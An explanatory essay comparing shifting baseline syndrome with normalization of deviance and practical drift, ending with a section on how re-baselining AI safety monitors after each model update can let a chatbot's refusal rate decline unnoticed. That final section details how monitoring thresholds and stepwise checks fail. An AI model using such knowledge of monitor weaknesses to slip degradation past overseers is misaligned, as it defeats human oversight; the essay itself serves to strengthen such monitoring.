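This may be a case of shifting baseline syndrome, but nobody asked the passengers what they expected to catch. The photographs show that the fish changed, but the only evidence about expectations is the price of the trips. Tourists may mainly be paying for a day at sea, and fuel costs and competition from other boats also affect the price. The passengers of 2007 were also mostly different people from those of 1957 and had no particular reason to know what earlier catches looked like.

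Even the oldest pictures are a late baseline, because commercial boats had already thinned out the reef sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and had been catching large groupers since at least the 1880s.

### Sparrows, pipits and the people who manage them

Britain has long-running counts of its birds, so researchers there can compare what people believe with what happened. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used online questionnaires to ask the public about long-term changes in ten species. The baseline against which people judged a species' abundance seemed to move with each generation. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that a few participants also showed personal amnesia, meaning they had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

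The survey, unlike most, also asked whether people wanted to conserve the three most threatened birds on the list. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely both to know about the decline and to support doing something about it. The magazine reports no such link for the cuckoo. The sparrow and pipit results are some evidence for Pauly's larger claim, though older people might support conservation more for reasons other than remembering when the birds were common.

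Three of the same researchers then studied people whose baselines have practical consequences. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021), they asked staff of British nature reserves about the current, maximum and target numbers of six bird species. Experience had no significant effect on any of their answers. The researchers calculated that a larger sample might find an effect, but one too small to matter in practice. They concluded that the syndrome may threaten conservation management less than people had thought.

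Managers and the public may differ because managers have records to consult. If so, an organization with good records would be largely protected from generational amnesia, as long as its staff read them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing reserves that have good records with reserves that have poor ones.

### How long does it take weather to become normal?

Most of these studies show that people's baselines differ, but not how fast a baseline moves. Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues estimated the speed in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They analyzed more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016, by county and week. Unusually hot or cold weeks made people post more about the weather, but they posted less when their county had had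 similar temperatures at the same time of year in recent years.

Moore and colleagues could therefore work out that people seemed to be comparing with conditions from roughly two to eight years earlier, whereas meteorologists use thirty years for a climate normal.

A window that short hides a slow trend well. If a place warms by 0.3°C per decade, the weather five years ago was on average only 0.15°C cooler than today's, too small a difference to feel amid ordinary week-to-week swings. When the researchers applied their estimate to climate projections, temperatures rose a great deal by 2100 but never became clearly unusual compared with the preceding few years.

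Few counties replace most of their residents in eight years, so this looks more like personal than generational change. It may not be amnesia, though, because people stop remarking on things for many reasons, including that everyone else has already remarked on them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped mentioning the weather. People had stopped finding the heat worth talking about, but they had not become comfortable with it. Twitter users are also not a cross-section of the country. And the two-to-eight-year figure is for weather, which people experience every day, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for fish.

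### A river that recovered

Nearly all the research concerns things getting worse. In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) studied a place that got worse and then better, Qunli New Town in the Chinese city of Harbin. The number of fish species in the Songhua River beside it fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020 after the city improved the water and restocked the river. Someone who arrived in 2010 would have seen only improvement, and might reasonably think the river had never been better.

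The researchers interviewed 42 people and surveyed 1,018 online, then compared the answers with official records. How long someone had known the area predicted how much they knew about it, but age did not. A 22-year-old student, for instance, had learned about the old town from a classmate whose family used to live there. Many earlier studies used age as a stand-in for experience, which works well enough in a fishing village where people start fishing at 15 and never leave, but works badly in a city full of newcomers.

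In the researchers' regression, a person who came to know Qunli ten years later than another would get about 21 percent fewer questions right about the area before its redevelopment, but also about 14 percent fewer right about its present state. Much of what looks like a lost baseline may therefore be unfamiliarity with the place, and researchers can't distinguish the two by asking only about the past.

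Most respondents judged the trends correctly, though some may have been guessing. People tended to say that everything had improved, which was correct for anyone who arrived after the recovery began in 2009. Some people who had lived through the earlier decline also reported only improvement, and Gao and colleagues count this as personal amnesia. But they also found that people who got their information from state-run television knew less about the area's past, so some of these respondents may have been misinformed rather than forgetful.

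### What 55 out of 64 can show

Soga and Gaston could not pool the 73 studies into one estimate because the researchers had measured such different things, so they counted how many results went in each direction. A study in which older people remembered slightly more fish counted the same as one in which they remembered ten times more, and a result did not need to be statistically significant to count. Older people had the higher baseline in 86 percent of measures if the 13 with mixed results are left out, and in 71 percent if they are included.

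The direction of the age gap is fairly secure. Researchers whose surveys show no gap may not publish them, and Soga and Gaston suspect this happened in fisheries, where 22 of 23 measures went the expected way. But chance could explain the overall split only if about 27 more measures had gone unpublished and all of them pointed the opposite way. Unpublished null results would point in both directions. Selective publication could much more easily exaggerate the size of the gap, which the count does not measure.

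The quality of the studies is a bigger worry. They averaged two on a five-point scale, and only about half controlled for any other difference between the age groups, such as sex. Roughly four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who live off the land or sea.

Most of the studies also lacked precise information on the site's past state, so they cannot fully meet the conditions that Papworth and colleagues set. Soga and Gaston reply that almost all the sites really were deteriorating, so false memories are unlikely to have had much influence. That is a fair reason to believe the older people's reports of a decline, but it doesn't show that they judged its size correctly.

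The studies in the review all compared old and young people at a single time, and none followed the same people as they aged. Two explanations can fit the pattern they found. Each generation may start with a poorer sea than the last and remember it accurately, or people of every generation may start with similar ideas and grow more nostalgic as they age. Dannevig's Murray cod fishers showed this pattern in 1903, which could mean that the cod were already disappearing or that old fishers have always talked this way. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask 30-year-olds what the sea is like, then ask the same people thirty years later what it was like when they were 30.

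This problem doesn't affect the Yangtze study, because older people's nostalgia can't explain why younger people would fail to recognize a paddlefish. Together with the bird surveys, the study makes generational amnesia about particular species well established. The evidence for personal amnesia is much weaker and comes mostly from a minority of respondents in surveys designed to look for something else.

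### Which past is the right one?

Calling a baseline "shifted" suggests that there is a correct one. Alleway and colleagues, who want researchers to use the concept more, think it often implies that nature was untouched until people spoiled it. In many places that is false, because Indigenous communities had managed the land and water for thousands of years. Colonial governments used the idea of a pristine landscape to justify removing these communities, and a baseline set at the arrival of European records leaves them out of the history.

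*Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities*, a 2025 philosophy paper, raises a related difficulty with coral reefs. Reefs have changed over time with or without human influence, so choosing how far back to look involves judging which state is normal or desirable. An old record can show what was there in 1920, but not whether that is the state to restore. Fisheries managers may even have good reasons to move a reference point if the sea can no longer support the old stock.

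The criticism undermines the habit of treating every lower expectation as a mistake. It doesn't help people who are unaware of what has been lost. People who know several past states can argue about which one to aim for, but someone who has never heard of the paddlefish can't argue for a past state that included it.

### Do shifted baselines change policy?

By 2012, the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, had been losing marine life for about two centuries. When officials set restoration objectives for it that year, they used data from the previous ten years and did not consider restoring its fish communities. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025) presents this as a case of the syndrome.

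This is the outcome Pauly feared, but forgetting may not have caused it. Officials who knew all about the earlier abundance could have chosen the same ten years, because recent surveys are more reliable than nineteenth-century catch records and a modest target is easier to defend to the fishing industry. To attribute the choice to shifting baseline syndrome, we would need to know what the officials believed about the North Sea's past, and planning documents rarely record that.

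Better evidence would come from cases in which someone restored a lost baseline and policy then changed. Alleway and colleagues describe one such case in southern Australia, where oyster reefs once lined much of the coast but vanished so completely that most people didn't know they had existed. After researchers documented the loss, governments and private donors paid for restoration, with more than 40 projects across five states by 2023. It is a good example, but Alleway and colleagues chose it because it worked, and they don't list the historical studies that everyone ignored. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence on why baselines shift systematically or why people fail to notice. Those features would make this a syndrome rather than just a difference between age groups.

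For *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, McClenachan and Neal (2023) asked 23 Maine lobster fishers when the nearby sea had last been "natural". On average, the fishers chose a time about ten years before they had started fishing. Pauly's account would put it at the start of their careers, so they had apparently learned something from older fishers, but ten years is short compared with the centuries that people have fished those waters. The fishers also thought halibut had always been rare there, although the fish were abundant in the 1800s.

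For most species, what the fishers wanted matched what they thought was natural. On average, they wanted plenty of the cod and herring they remembered but did not ask for halibut, which they had no memory of. With 23 people, this is suggestive at best, and some may have described as natural the sea they would have liked anyway. But the result is close to what Pauly predicted, and the fishers' views matter because Maine's lobster fishers help manage their own fishery.

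Fishers' views of cod also differed between generations. Long-time fishers thought of a natural sea as full of cod, but that memory was fading among some younger fishers, who had started after the stock crashed in the 1990s. In the interviews, fishers also doubted that they would regain access to the fishery even if the cod recovered, which is an obstacle unrelated to forgetting.

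## Do the two accounts describe the same process?

A young Maine lobster fisher who thinks halibut were always rare and a NASA manager who tolerates falling foam both accept less than people once expected. But the manager knew the original requirement. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, and that the question was how they defined the risk. The fisher has never heard of the old abundance, so has no earlier standard to redefine.

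The two accounts therefore describe different processes, although one can lead into the other.

| | Normalization of deviance | Shifting baseline syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reference point? | An organization, in its requirements and reviews | Individuals, in their memories and early experience |
| Does anyone decide to move it? | Usually, in a series of official decisions | No |
| Is the old standard still on file? | Yes, and people know it | Sometimes, in old records that few people read or trust |
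| What feedback sustains the drift? | Nothing bad happens after each acceptance | None is needed, because people can't miss what they never knew |
| Time scale | One flight to the next, adding up over years | Careers or generations |
| Role of turnover | Not necessary, but newcomers can make the change permanent | Necessary for generational amnesia, though not for personal amnesia |

This difference matters for reversing the drift. Old records should help Pauly's scientists, who lacked information, but NASA's managers already had the requirement and needed someone with the power to enforce it.

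### Would better records help?

Old records have changed some fisheries targets. Besides the oyster reefs, Alleway and colleagues describe the snapper fishery of eastern Australia, where researchers reconstructed catches from up to 60 years before the official stock assessment began. Managers moved the start of their model back and added the historical catch rates. In the Baltic, estimates of cod stocks before the Second World War showed managers the size of the stock under light fishing, and the managers included new baselines in their reference points.

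Alleway and colleagues selected these successes, and they also report that researchers have not widely adopted information from the past. Pauly suggests one reason in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, where he complains that many fisheries scientists regard such information as anecdotal. A scientist who has read about tuna in the Kattegat but doesn't accept the story as evidence no longer has amnesia, yet will set the same target as before.

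At NASA, the anomaly records introduced after *Challenger* did not prevent a second accident. This is an imperfect test of them, because budget cuts later weakened the trend analysis. With a full count of bipod foam losses, the reviewers in October 2002 might at least have questioned the estimate that another loss was very unlikely. But Lambert Austin's email about the no-debris requirement didn't change how managers treated the foam during *Columbia*'s last flight, so another copy of the requirement probably wouldn't have helped.

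### Would independent authority help?

Vaughan points out that NASA's safety staff couldn't run their own tests to challenge a project's assessment. An independent body with the power to stop a launch could have insisted on the original requirement. The Columbia board recommended such a body, funded directly by headquarters and not responsible for schedule or cost.

Independence should help much less in a fishery, because a scientist who started work in 1990 takes that year's fish stocks as the baseline, whoever employs them. Pauly's original example was of scientists, who were there to assess fish stocks rather than profit from them.

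Independent authority may well be the right remedy for normalization, but the shuttle program provides too little evidence to confirm it, because NASA never gave its post-*Challenger* safety office the authority that the Commission had recommended. NASA's outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally, and safety personnel rarely heard about a problem unless engineers had already called it serious. After *Columbia*, NASA rushed to design a new safety center before the board had published its report, then discovered that the center wasn't the independent authority the board wanted. In 2005, Vaughan asked whether the center would have enough power to overturn long-settled judgments about particular risks.

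### Old hands and newcomers

The accounts also differ on who is likely to be most worried. If Pauly is right, it should be the people who have been there longest, because they remember something better, and the surveys of fishers and farmers usually show this pattern. Vaughan's account suggests that newcomers will be more worried, because people who have approved a departure from the standard several times become committed to it, especially once their colleagues know. A new engineer who reads that the tolerance for gas damage is zero, then sees a photograph of a charred O-ring, may be the only person alarmed.

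An organization could easily test this by asking staff how serious they consider a recurring fault and comparing the answers by length of service. Vaughan's chapter contains no such comparison for NASA. The interviews with experienced pilots who had got used to bad weather are weak evidence for her view.

The practical advice differs too. On Pauly's account, an organization should keep the people who remember earlier conditions. Vaughan suggests bringing in sociologists and anthropologists to study the workplace, and replacing them every year before they absorb its assumptions.

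The two accounts overlap in how they describe newcomers, who soon come to accept existing practice. According to Vaughan, once a practice is established, newcomers may take over "without questioning the status quo". Others object at first, then go along after hearing the reasoning and learning that this is how things are done. A newcomer who never questions the practice is close to Pauly's young scientist. For example, an engineer who joined the shuttle program in 1995 would have found tile repairs in the maintenance budget and might not have questioned them.

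So normalization can produce a shifted baseline if one group accepts a departure from the standard and its successors inherit the result. Watching the successors work won't show which process is responsible, so someone has to ask them whether they know the original standard and the reason for it. Austin knew both in 2003, which is one reason to classify the foam case mainly as normalization, even after 22 years of flights.

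### Drift without accepting or forgetting anything

An organization can also drift when nobody has accepted a lower standard or forgotten the old one. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictures work as a space with three edges. Past one edge the company fails financially, past another the workload is unbearable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. People keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, but these two pressures turn the variations into a steady migration toward the safety edge.

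Backup defenses can hide the movement, because breaking one has no immediate effect. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had dealt with its cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, each trying to save time or money. None of them could easily see how their decisions combined with everyone else's. Rasmussen adds that if one slip hadn't set off an accident like this, another probably would have later. That is plausible but nearly impossible to check.

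Rasmussen's account also offers an explanation of why drift resumes after a safety campaign. A campaign works only while it keeps countering the pressure to save money and effort, and when designers add a safety margin, people tend to adapt until they have used it up. Rasmussen would rather make the limit of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it. That would have been difficult with the foam, since nobody at NASA knew how large a piece was too large.

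Rasmussen also disagrees with the Columbia board about independent safety staff. Where regulators set goals instead of detailed rules, he argues, safety becomes part of ordinary management and a separate safety organization is obsolete. The shuttle's history supports the board's view. Vaughan notes that a single office remained responsible for cost, schedule and safety after *Challenger*, and safety lost priority when budgets tightened.

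Daily work can also drift away from written rules without anyone revising the rules. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure.

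Bisbey's undergraduate thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (2014), explains Snook's theory step by step. Designers write procedures for the worst case. Most days are nothing like that, so each group drops the steps it doesn't need, and the work goes well. Then an emergency makes the groups depend on one another. Each assumes the others are following the written rules, although it has stopped following some of them itself.

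Snook adds an explanation of how groups can drift away from one another as well as from the written rules. Many of the hospital and fire-service cases that researchers have called normalization of deviance fit his description better than Vaughan's, and so does the *Columbia* management team's failure to hold its required daily meetings.

Writers often use these labels loosely. Bisbey attributes the loss of *Columbia* to practical drift, while *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online teaching page, uses the two shuttle accidents to illustrate both drift toward danger and normalization of deviance. The page also cites two critics. Sidney Dekker points out that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, and Erik Hollnagel argues that drift is normally toward success, as people learn to handle uncertainty. Drift can still be dangerous, but both objections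 are further reasons to look for departures where nothing went wrong. Bisbey found little direct research on practical drift, so no one knows how often it leads to accidents.

### When standards become stricter

A moving reference point can also make people less tolerant. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6 percent, and they began to call some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half did not change their judgments in this way.

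In separate experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to answer consistently, offered $10 to each of the five most consistent, or made the drop sudden instead of gradual.

They also had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching. The students' reference point had moved, and their standard had become stricter. A real ethics board might likewise conclude that research was as bad as ever, even though clearly unethical proposals had nearly disappeared.

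The researchers also ran the dot experiment in reverse, raising the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, and students then called fewer in-between dots blue. This resembles Vaughan's routine signals, since O-ring damage seemed less alarming as it became more common. The parallel is loose, though, because the students had no stake in the answer and no engineering theory to defend.

A wider category can mean a higher or lower standard, depending on what people are looking for. People who count more proposals as unethical have raised their standard, while people who count a foot-long snapper as a trophy because the biggest fish are gone have lowered theirs. Levari and colleagues did not test anything like the fish example, but the same habit of judging by recent examples could produce both results.

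Feedback can also reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from 51 people who judged similar dots online as the share of blue ones dropped from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, participants called more of the dots blue when blue became rare, as before. When they were told after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue and even missed some obvious blue ones. Lyu and colleagues think that because most mistakes are false alarms when targets are rare, people who hear about their mistakes become reluctant to report a target. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had just finished the rounds with feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

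A safe landing may have had a similar effect at NASA. An engineer who had warned against the flight would seem to have raised a false alarm and might hesitate to warn again. But the experimenters had decided in advance which dots counted as blue, whereas a safe landing didn't show that the joint was sound.

### What to check before using either label

Normalization of deviance requires evidence that:

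- a standard existed before the departures, and the people involved knew about it
- they noticed the departures and accepted them more than once
- later acceptances relied on earlier ones, or on nothing bad having happened, more than on new evidence about the danger
- the people who accepted the departures came to believe they were tolerable (if they still thought them dangerous and a manager overruled them, Perrow's explanation fits better)

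Shifting baseline syndrome requires evidence that:

- conditions really changed, according to a source that doesn't depend on the memories in question
- the people judging the present either don't know the earlier state or misremember it, and in the generational form their idea of normal depends on when they arrived
- they use that idea of normal to judge a change or set a target, and would judge differently if they knew and believed the older record

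## How can change build up when AI monitoring is re-baselined after every update?

A monitoring baseline can drift even if nobody has forgotten the original standard or agreed to lower it. If each new version of a model is slightly worse than the last, comparing it only with the previous version is enough to cause drift. Researchers should estimate how much drift these comparisons would cause on their own before attributing it to habit or forgetting.

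### The routine

Suppose a company monitors how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests, such as for help making a weapon. Before release, staff test the model on a set of harmful requests and record the share it refuses as the baseline. They set an alert threshold a little below the baseline, release the model, and score a sample of live conversations every week. A month later, engineers update the model. Staff run the test on the new version, record its score as the new baseline, set a new threshold from it, and resume the weekly scoring.

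Commercial software automates most of these steps. AWS's *Baseline calculation, drift detection and lifecycle with ClarifyCheck and QualityCheck steps* describes software that calculates a new baseline every time a customer retrains a model. The customer uses two settings to choose whether to check the new model against the old baseline and which baseline to keep for later checks.

| Check the new model against the old baseline? | Baseline kept for later | Effect if repeated at every update |
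|---|---|---|
| Yes | Old | Anchored comparison |
| Yes | New | Stepwise comparison |
| No | Old | No check between versions, though the old baseline survives |
| No | New | No check between versions, and the baseline moves each time |

AWS presents the first two combinations as ordinary choices for regular retraining, so one true-or-false setting determines whether the comparison is anchored or stepwise. AWS suggests the third for customers who are retraining because live monitoring has found a violation.

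Databricks, another software company, also offers both kinds of comparison. Its *Data profiling metric tables* describes "consecutive drift", which compares one period's data with the previous period's, and "baseline drift", which compares it with a fixed table. The software calculates baseline drift only if the customer supplies that table, so customers who don't will have only the consecutive comparison.

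Live monitoring can't replace a check between versions. After a reset, it shows only whether the new model has changed since its release. If the new version was already worse than the old one at release, the new baseline includes that loss.

Alerts can also lead to resets. Databricks' *Monitor alerts* suggests using a drift alert as a sign that a model needs retraining, and Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *DriftGuard* for a model that detects toxic comments. When any of several measures moves too far from a reference batch, their system updates the model on the kinds of comments it is most likely to get wrong. Updating raised the share of toxic comments caught from 71 to 85 percent in one experiment and from 85 to 88 percent in the other. But if staff re-baseline after each update, the models that drift most will also have their baselines moved most often.

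### Why staff reset the baseline

An old baseline can be wrong for a new model. Data scientists at the retailer Target use a language model to score, from 1 to 10, how well the shop's product recommendations fit. Diapers and oven cleaner, recommended to someone looking at flavored beer, scored 1. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, found that different models used the scale differently even with the same guidance. The best alert threshold was 3 for OpenAI's o3, 2 for GPT-5 and 5 for an older open model, Mixtral 8×7B. If the team had replaced Mixtral with GPT-5 and kept the threshold at 5, it would have received alerts about many recommendations that were fine.

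The judge's instructions didn't transfer well between models either. When the team gave GPT-5 a set it had tuned for o3, a measure of how well the scores separated good recommendations from bad fell from 0.836 to 0.528, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) simulated monitoring at four sites that used the same model, with drift injected at known times. When each site was compared with data pooled from all four, the monitors wrongly reported drift in about 35 percent of the batches that had none. With each site's own data as the reference, this fell to about 14 percent, while the share of real drift detected fell only from 90 to 86 percent. The study compared hospitals rather than model versions, but the same reasoning applies to versions. A reference taken from a different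 hospital or version will produce alerts about differences that nobody needs to fix.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues also tested a reference that moved gradually toward each site's recent data. To keep drifted data out, they updated it only when the test found no drift. This is a sensible precaution against sudden changes, but a change too slow for the test to detect would still get in. Their simulation injected shifts of 20 to 50 percent, so it doesn't show how often slow changes would get through.

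False alarms matter because people have to look into them. Target's team chose its current instructions for o3 partly because they reduced alerts to a number that reviewers could handle. According to the percentages that Nesen and colleagues report, total alerts on the test set fell from 101 to 85. The net loss of 16 alerts consisted of 13 correct alerts and 3 false alarms. Nesen and colleagues state this loss openly, and the new instructions did produce fewer false alarms for the most common type of recommendation. Still, when staff reset a monitor, they can choose a threshold because it suits their workload, and they may lose alerts they needed.

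### Twelve small losses

Suppose the chatbot starts out refusing 98 percent of harmful requests. Staff allow each version's refusal rate to fall up to 1 percentage point below the previous version's, and each version's rate falls by 0.8 points. The table compares this rule with one that allows a drop of up to 3 points from the original model.

| Version | Correct refusals | Lowest rate allowed, stepwise | Lowest rate allowed, anchored |
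|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Update 2 | 96.4% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Update 3 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Update 4 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 95.0% (alert) |
| Update 8 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 95.0% (alert) |
| Update 12 | 88.4% | 88.2% | 95.0% (alert) |

After twelve updates the refusal rate is 88.4 percent, and the stepwise rule has produced no alert. The anchored rule produces an alert at the fourth update, when the total loss reaches 3.2 points, even though its tolerance is three times as wide as the stepwise rule's.

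The decline is easier to see when measured in failures. As the refusal rate fell from 98 to 88.4 percent, the number of harmful requests answered out of 1,000 would have risen from 20 with the original model to 116 with the twelfth update, nearly six times as many. The first update lowered the refusal rate by only 0.8 points, but that raises the number of harmful answers from 20 to 28, an increase of 40 percent. If staff had set their tolerance as a 25 percent rise in failures, they would have stopped at the first update.

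### What a test set can detect

The table assumes that staff know each refusal rate exactly. In practice they estimate it from a limited number of test cases, so small changes are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the refusal rates of two versions. With a two-sided 5 percent test (one that would report a nonexistent difference 5 percent of the time) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, the number of cases needed for each version is roughly

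*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two percentages just mentioned. *n* is about 5,700 for the step from 98 to 97.2 percent, and about 100 for the whole fall from 98 to 88.4 percent. Because the formula squares the difference in rates, detecting a small step takes a disproportionately large sample.

A company with 500 test cases would have about a 13 percent chance of detecting any one of the early steps, but would be almost certain to detect the total decline. It could therefore have the data to find the decline and still miss it by comparing each version only with the one before.

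More test cases would help, but less than one might expect. Even with 5,700 cases per version and a true fall of 0.8 points, the first test would show a fall of more than 1 point about one time in four by chance. Staff would then get an alert, but if they repeated the test on fresh cases, they would usually find a fall of less than 1 point and might reasonably call the alert a false alarm. The version would indeed be within the tolerance, but the next baseline would still include the 0.8-point loss.

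### Random steps and biased steps

Twelve losses in a row is a pessimistic assumption. Suppose instead that each update is as likely to raise the refusal rate as to lower it, and that the changes are independent, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.8 points. Gains then cancel many of the losses. Because the variances of independent changes add, the typical total change after *n* updates is 0.8 × √*n* points, which is 2.8 points after 12 updates and 5.5 after 48. If every update lowers the rate by 0.8 points, the total loss grows in proportion to *n* and reaches 9.6 points after 12 updates and 38.4 after 48.

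Real updates could easily combine a steady bias with random variation. Suppose each update loses 0.2 points on average, with random variation of 0.8 points around that. After *n* updates, the accumulated bias is 0.2 × *n* and the typical random change is 0.8 × √*n*, so the two are equal at 16 updates. Before then, random variation could easily hide the bias. A team that updates every month might need more than a year to detect it, even with perfect measurements.

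A stepwise check works better against random steps than the phrase "baseline creep" suggests. If proposed updates are neutral on average and staff reject every version that loses more than 1 point, they remove the worst updates but none of the best. With steps of the size above, accepted versions would gain about 0.16 points each on average, at least until the refusal rate neared 100 percent. The medical laboratory in Pune, which found no cumulative shift after five lots of reagent, may have been in a similar position.

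The check fails when successive updates keep changing the chatbot's behavior in the same direction, each by less than the tolerance. Engineers who repeatedly try to make a chatbot cheaper to run, or less likely to refuse harmless questions, might unintentionally lose a few correct refusals each time. The direction of the changes therefore matters more than their size, and staff can't tell from one update whether the changes keep going the same way.

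### A tolerance that widens by itself

Some monitoring rules set the tolerance from the recent spread of the readings. For example, a rule might produce an alert when a reading falls more than three standard deviations below the average of the last twelve. The advantage is that noisier measures get wider limits without anyone having to choose them.

A steady decline, however, adds to the spread. If each of the last twelve readings was one step lower than the one before, the next will be 6.5 steps below their average. Their standard deviation is about 3.6 steps, so the new reading is only 1.8 standard deviations below average and doesn't trigger an alert. The size of the step cancels out, so this is true whether the chatbot loses 0.8 points per version or 4. In the 0.8-point example, the thirteenth update would be 5.2 points below the average, and the rule would allow a drop of up to 8.7.

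If the readings had been steady before the decline, the rule would probably trigger alerts for the first few bad versions. Once those versions entered the average, the alerts would stop, and staff might conclude that the problem had gone away.

### Drugs that may be slightly worse than the last

Medical statisticians have worried about this kind of loss for years. When an effective drug exists, doctors generally consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug can pass even if it is slightly less effective, as long as the difference is within an agreed margin. Such a drug may still be useful because it has fewer side effects or is easier to take. But if drug B is tested against A, and then C against B, each can be slightly worse than the one before, and a long enough chain could end with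 a drug that doesn't work, a problem statisticians call bio-creep.

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated it with 1,000 chains of trials for each set of assumptions. Each chain began with a trial against placebo and continued with ten non-inferiority trials, with 500 patients in each treatment group. The first drug was clearly effective: patients on placebo suffered the outcome it was meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients taking the drug. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the current drug's estimated advantage over placebo, after allowing for uncertainty, and it replaced the current drug as the comparator if it appeared better.

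They found that bio-creep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. Even under the least favorable assumptions, only 6 percent of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug (defined as one with a ratio of 1.1 or less), and 1 percent to the approval of a harmful one. In a typical chain, the effect of the standard treatment went up and down instead of steadily falling.

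The results got worse when the drugs' effects changed between trials. In one version, the share of patients who could respond to this class of drug fell steadily from 95 to 45 percent, as might happen if people who had found a drug that worked stopped volunteering. Up to 16 percent of chains approved an ineffective drug, and up to 5 percent approved a harmful one. Larger trials helped less than before. If analysts also ignored the uncertainty in the estimate of the current drug's effect, the figures rose to 48 and 36 percent.

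In most of Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, new drugs came from a fixed pool, regardless of which drug was in use. They also tried making each new drug resemble the current one but slightly worse on average. With small variation between drugs, and patients' responsiveness still declining, the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23 percent, even with the correct analysis. This result is the most relevant to software because engineers usually build a new model version from the previous one.

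The rule in these simulations was also stricter than a stepwise check, because it required an estimate of how each new drug would compare with placebo. That estimate was the sum of the results along the chain, so every approval still depended on the first trial. The chains that went wrong tended to be those in which the first drug had looked better than it was. A company that compares version 12 only with version 11 has no fixed reference point like the placebo.

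*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, suggests that researchers may also set relatively wide margins to save the time and money that larger trials require. AI developers have a weaker incentive to do this because running another few thousand test cases is cheaper than recruiting patients, although having experts check the answers may not be.

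### Medical software that changes after approval

The closest formal study of AI updates comes from the same university department. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting companies change AI-based medical software without a new review each time if they followed a plan agreed in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what rule such a plan should contain. They simulated software that classifies patients as having a disease or not. They counted a new version as acceptable if it was better than the reference version on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

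Researchers compared several rules for approving updates, including a stepwise rule, which used the last approved version as the reference, and an anchored rule, which used the original. A third rule required each new version to be acceptable against every version approved so far, with stricter control of statistical errors.

In the first simulation, the researchers tried to cause creep. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. They note that a well-meaning company could do something like this by accident, for instance by making its software simpler or cheaper. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.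 The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Rule | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original, no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When performance declined gradually, the stepwise rule approved about nine updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity, while the anchored rule approved about one and lost almost none. The anchored rule did worse in the second simulation. Once the software had improved by 10 points, a later version could lose nearly all of that gain and still be acceptable compared with the original. The anchored rule approved more than 40 updates, many of them bad, while the stepwise rule approved fewer than 3.

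An old baseline can be too lenient as well as too strict. For the chatbot, a limit of 3 points below the original score would be too lenient if later versions reached 99.9 percent, because the score could then fall almost 5 points without an alert.

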